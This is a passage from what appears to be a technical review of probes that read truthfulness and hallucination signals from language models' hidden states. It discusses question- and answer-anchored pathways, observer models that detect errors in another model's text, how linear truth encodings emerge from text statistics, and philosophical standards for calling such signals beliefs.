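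In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo and colleagues examined where a probe's information comes from after the model has answered. They tested 12 language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets. GPT-4o marked the most important words in each question and answer. For "What is the capital of South Carolina?", these were "capital", "South Carolina" and the answer, "Columbia". Three tests followed:

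- In the blocking test, they stopped all later tokens from attending to the marked question words, in every layer up to the one the probe reads. If the probe's verdict changed, they called the case question-anchored, and otherwise answer-anchored.
- In the patching test, they took correctly answered questions and replaced the marked words with those from another question, leaving the answer as it was. The probe's verdict changed much more often in question-anchored cases.
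- In the answer-only test, they removed the question and ran the model on the answer alone. The probe's output changed substantially in question-anchored cases and hardly at all in answer-anchored ones.

Blocking random question words had almost no effect, and patching random words changed fewer verdicts than patching the marked ones.

The blocking test alone cannot establish that there are two mechanisms, because it defines the groups by the same change it measures. Probe decisions close to the cut-off also change more easily, so the groups may differ partly in the probe's confidence. The other two tests are better evidence because they apply new interventions to groups already formed. Luo and colleagues also estimated how strongly attention from the question to the answer affected the probe's decision. The distribution of these estimates had two peaks, one near zero and one much higher,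 which suggests two groups of cases rather than a continuous range.

The patching test raises doubt about whether the answer-anchored signal tracks truth. "Columbia" is correct when the question asks for the capital of South Carolina but wrong for almost every other question. If the probe still classifies it as true after the question has changed, the probe must be using some property of the answer itself, such as its familiarity or fluency. A text-only encoder trained on the answers would show whether their wording is enough to separate true answers from hallucinated ones.

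Question-anchored cases involved more popular subjects and had more correct answers. But Cheang and colleagues found that information flowed just as strongly from the names of famous people when the model answered wrongly, so a strong flow from the question does not guarantee a correct answer. Cheang and colleagues also grouped cases by how the model produced its answer, whereas Luo and colleagues grouped them by how the probe arrived at its classification.

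Another probe predicted from the hidden states which group a case belonged to, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.93 for three of the models. Luo and colleagues call this self-awareness, but the result shows only that an outside classifier can predict the group, and it might need only the subject's popularity to do so. Dividing the cases still helps detection. On Natural Questions with Llama-3-8B, an ordinary probe scored 0.702, a pair of ordinary probes 0.712, and a pair specialised for the two groups 0.746. Adjusting the attention from answer to question according to the predicted group raised the score to 0.791.

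### Detecting errors in another model's text

An observer model reads text that another model wrote, and a probe uses the observer's hidden states to detect errors. The observer has no access to the other model's hidden states, so the probe can rely only on the text and what the observer has learned about the world.

In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) used Gemma-2 models to read text written by OpenAI models. Each example was a source passage followed by a continuation that was either faithful or contained a planted error. A linear probe classified the continuation from the Gemma-2 model's hidden state at the final full stop. Its F1 score was 0.99 on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 0.97 on summaries of BBC articles. The score was 0.75 on ContraTales, and 0.84 with the largest Gemma-2 model tested. ContraTales consists of stories in which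 the last sentence contradicts an earlier one, for example when a bald character goes for a haircut. A baseline that measured word overlap with the source scored 0.66 on these stories. The baselines did not include a text encoder trained on the labels.

Rathmayr and colleagues also asked the observers in their RAGTruth study directly whether any part of a response was unsupported. The probability of a "yes" gave an AUROC of only 0.418 to 0.728, far below that of the probes. This gap between hidden states and stated verdicts appeared when the observers judged errors they had not made, so a similar gap in a model judging its own responses need not mean that it is concealing knowledge of its errors. The gap may also be smaller than it looks, since they tried only one untuned prompt.

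Probes on the observers' hidden states from before the response began scored just 0.52. Six models answered each RAGTruth prompt, and the prompt alone gives no basis for ranking their six responses. The score is still surprisingly low, because hallucination rates differ so much between the three tasks that recognising the task should give about 0.73 on the full test set. One possible explanation is that the 5,000 responses in this comparison came mostly from one task.

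Both studies gave the observer the source text. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to the factual accuracy of long answers. Its probes on smaller open models also worked on text from other models. Here the observer may detect an error because it has learned the fact, even if the model that wrote the text never did.

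The difference between true and hallucinated responses therefore may not reflect what the model that wrote them knew, but this does not show that the model lacked the knowledge. Rathmayr and colleagues did not test probes on the hidden states of the six models that wrote the responses. Two of those models are closed, so their hidden states are unavailable.

### How text statistics could produce a truth signal

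Developers do not train language models to label statements as true or false, so the signal must come from something else. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that true statements tend to occur near true ones, and false statements near false ones. A model that detects one false statement can then predict the next more accurately.

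Their evidence from real text is weaker than it seems, because it may show that denials cluster together, not falsehoods. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, 2.09% of the events with a definite label were "certain-false", and two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened. In a true report that two companies did not merge, the merger would be labeled certain-false.

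The main contribution is a small model in which the whole process can be observed. Each training sequence has two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. When there are many possible attributes, working out which case applies lowers the model's loss on the second attribute by up to H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits. This limit is one bit at ρ = 0.5 and about 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99.

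The model has a single layer. For a subject, it learns to subtract the subject's vector and add that of the stored attribute. For an attribute, it does the reverse. If all these terms have weight 1, the sums are

- (−France + Paris) + (France − Paris) = 0 for "France, Paris",
- (−France + Paris) + (Italy − Rome) for "France, Rome".

The four vectors in the second sum are at right angles to each other and have length 1, so the sum has length 2. The hidden state also contains other terms, but it is shorter when the pair is correct. The layer then divides the hidden state by its length, which enlarges the other terms for correct pairs. This makes the next prediction more confident and lets a linear probe separate correct pairs from incorrect ones, which no linear probe can do without the division.

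In a version with more trainable parts and ρ = 0.99, the model memorised the facts within 1,000 training batches, but the linear signal appeared only after about 7,500. Small transformers trained on English sentences with the same structure went through the same two phases.

Ravfogel and colleagues then tested two predictions on Llama-3-8B. The probability of a statement's correct last word was about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones. Adding three times the difference between the average true and false hidden states at layer 11 tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences. Changing the signal therefore affects the output as expected in this setting, which supports the claim that the model uses it. The test covers only statements about which language a person speaks, and they describe their mechanism as probably one of several.

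In this account, "true" means that an attribute matches the one that usually accompanies the subject in the training text. If most of that text linked smashed mirrors to bad luck, the superstition would count as true. An associated hallucination would too, because the model generates the attribute it has stored. This is one reason falsehoods supplied to the model could be easier to detect than those it generates.

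### From a signal to a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, object that labelled examples cannot distinguish truth from other properties. Researchers can label only statements whose truth is settled, and on these, truth coincides with properties such as being easy to verify online, widely believed or accepted by scientists. A probe that had learned one of those properties instead would classify the labelled statements correctly but might fail on the disputed or obscure questions for which a detector would be most useful.

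In a repeat of Azaria and Mitchell's experiment with a larger Llama model, probes classified 81 to 83% of scientific statements correctly but only 37 to 41% of their negations. Adding the original statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negations to between 53 and 60%.

Dropping the labels does not solve the problem. Contrast-consistent search requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to one. For any statement *x* and property *P*, however,

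Pr(*x* and *P*(*x*)) + Pr(not (*x* and *P*(*x*))) = 1,

so "true and widely believed" satisfies the requirement as well as "true" does. In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests the method met its objective almost perfectly, but its accuracy was only 50 to 57%, usually because it had learned to detect negation. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found similar failures with a wider range of methods, including probes trained on easy labelled examples and applied to harder ones. On politicians' statements, most methods picked up political leaning more readily than factual accuracy.

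Even a signal that tracks truth perfectly may not be the model's knowledge. Suppose someone forecasts share prices accurately by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle, but they are not what he believes, because he buys shares on the opposite view. A contrastive encoder can likewise produce an accurate signal by reversing what the model believes.

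Better data and interventions can rule out many of the alternatives, which is the best reply to the objection. The negation failure is the weaker part of the objection, since Levinstein and Herrmann tested only three of the last nine layers of a 60-layer model, and Poulis and colleagues later found probes in middle layers that handled both affirmative and negated statements. Better data can also rule out some of the properties that coincide with truth. An encoder that separates TruthfulQA's true answers from its misconceptions is unlikely to be detecting popular belief, though it may still detect what reference works say or how the answers are worded. Agreement with reference works may be good enough for a user who wants fewer errors about settled facts, but it is not enough to show what the model believes.

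Levinstein and Herrmann do not conclude that language models lack beliefs. Tracking the truth could help a model predict text, so they regard the question as empirical. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right where the model should know the answer.
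- Coherence: it respects negation and other logical relations, and rephrasing does not change it.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it, in the way it would rely on a belief, when producing text.

Experiments on contrastive encoders mostly measure accuracy. The transfer tests with rephrased and negated statements give evidence about coherence and uniformity, but the results are mixed. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) criticises three assumptions behind earlier truth probes and uses more than two classes because a model may have no belief about a statement. An encoder with only a true and a hallucinated prototype has no class for such statements.

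The hardest requirement to test is that the model uses the signal. It may do so even if editing the signal has no effect. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes this point about removing one direction in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". An edit that raises the share of truthful answers is better evidence, but Herrmann and Levinstein's standard requires a more specific effect. In their example, a model advises someone going out in the rain with a choice of an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Pushing the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false should make the model recommend the newspaper, which still gives some shelter. An edit that only made the model more hesitant would not produce that change.
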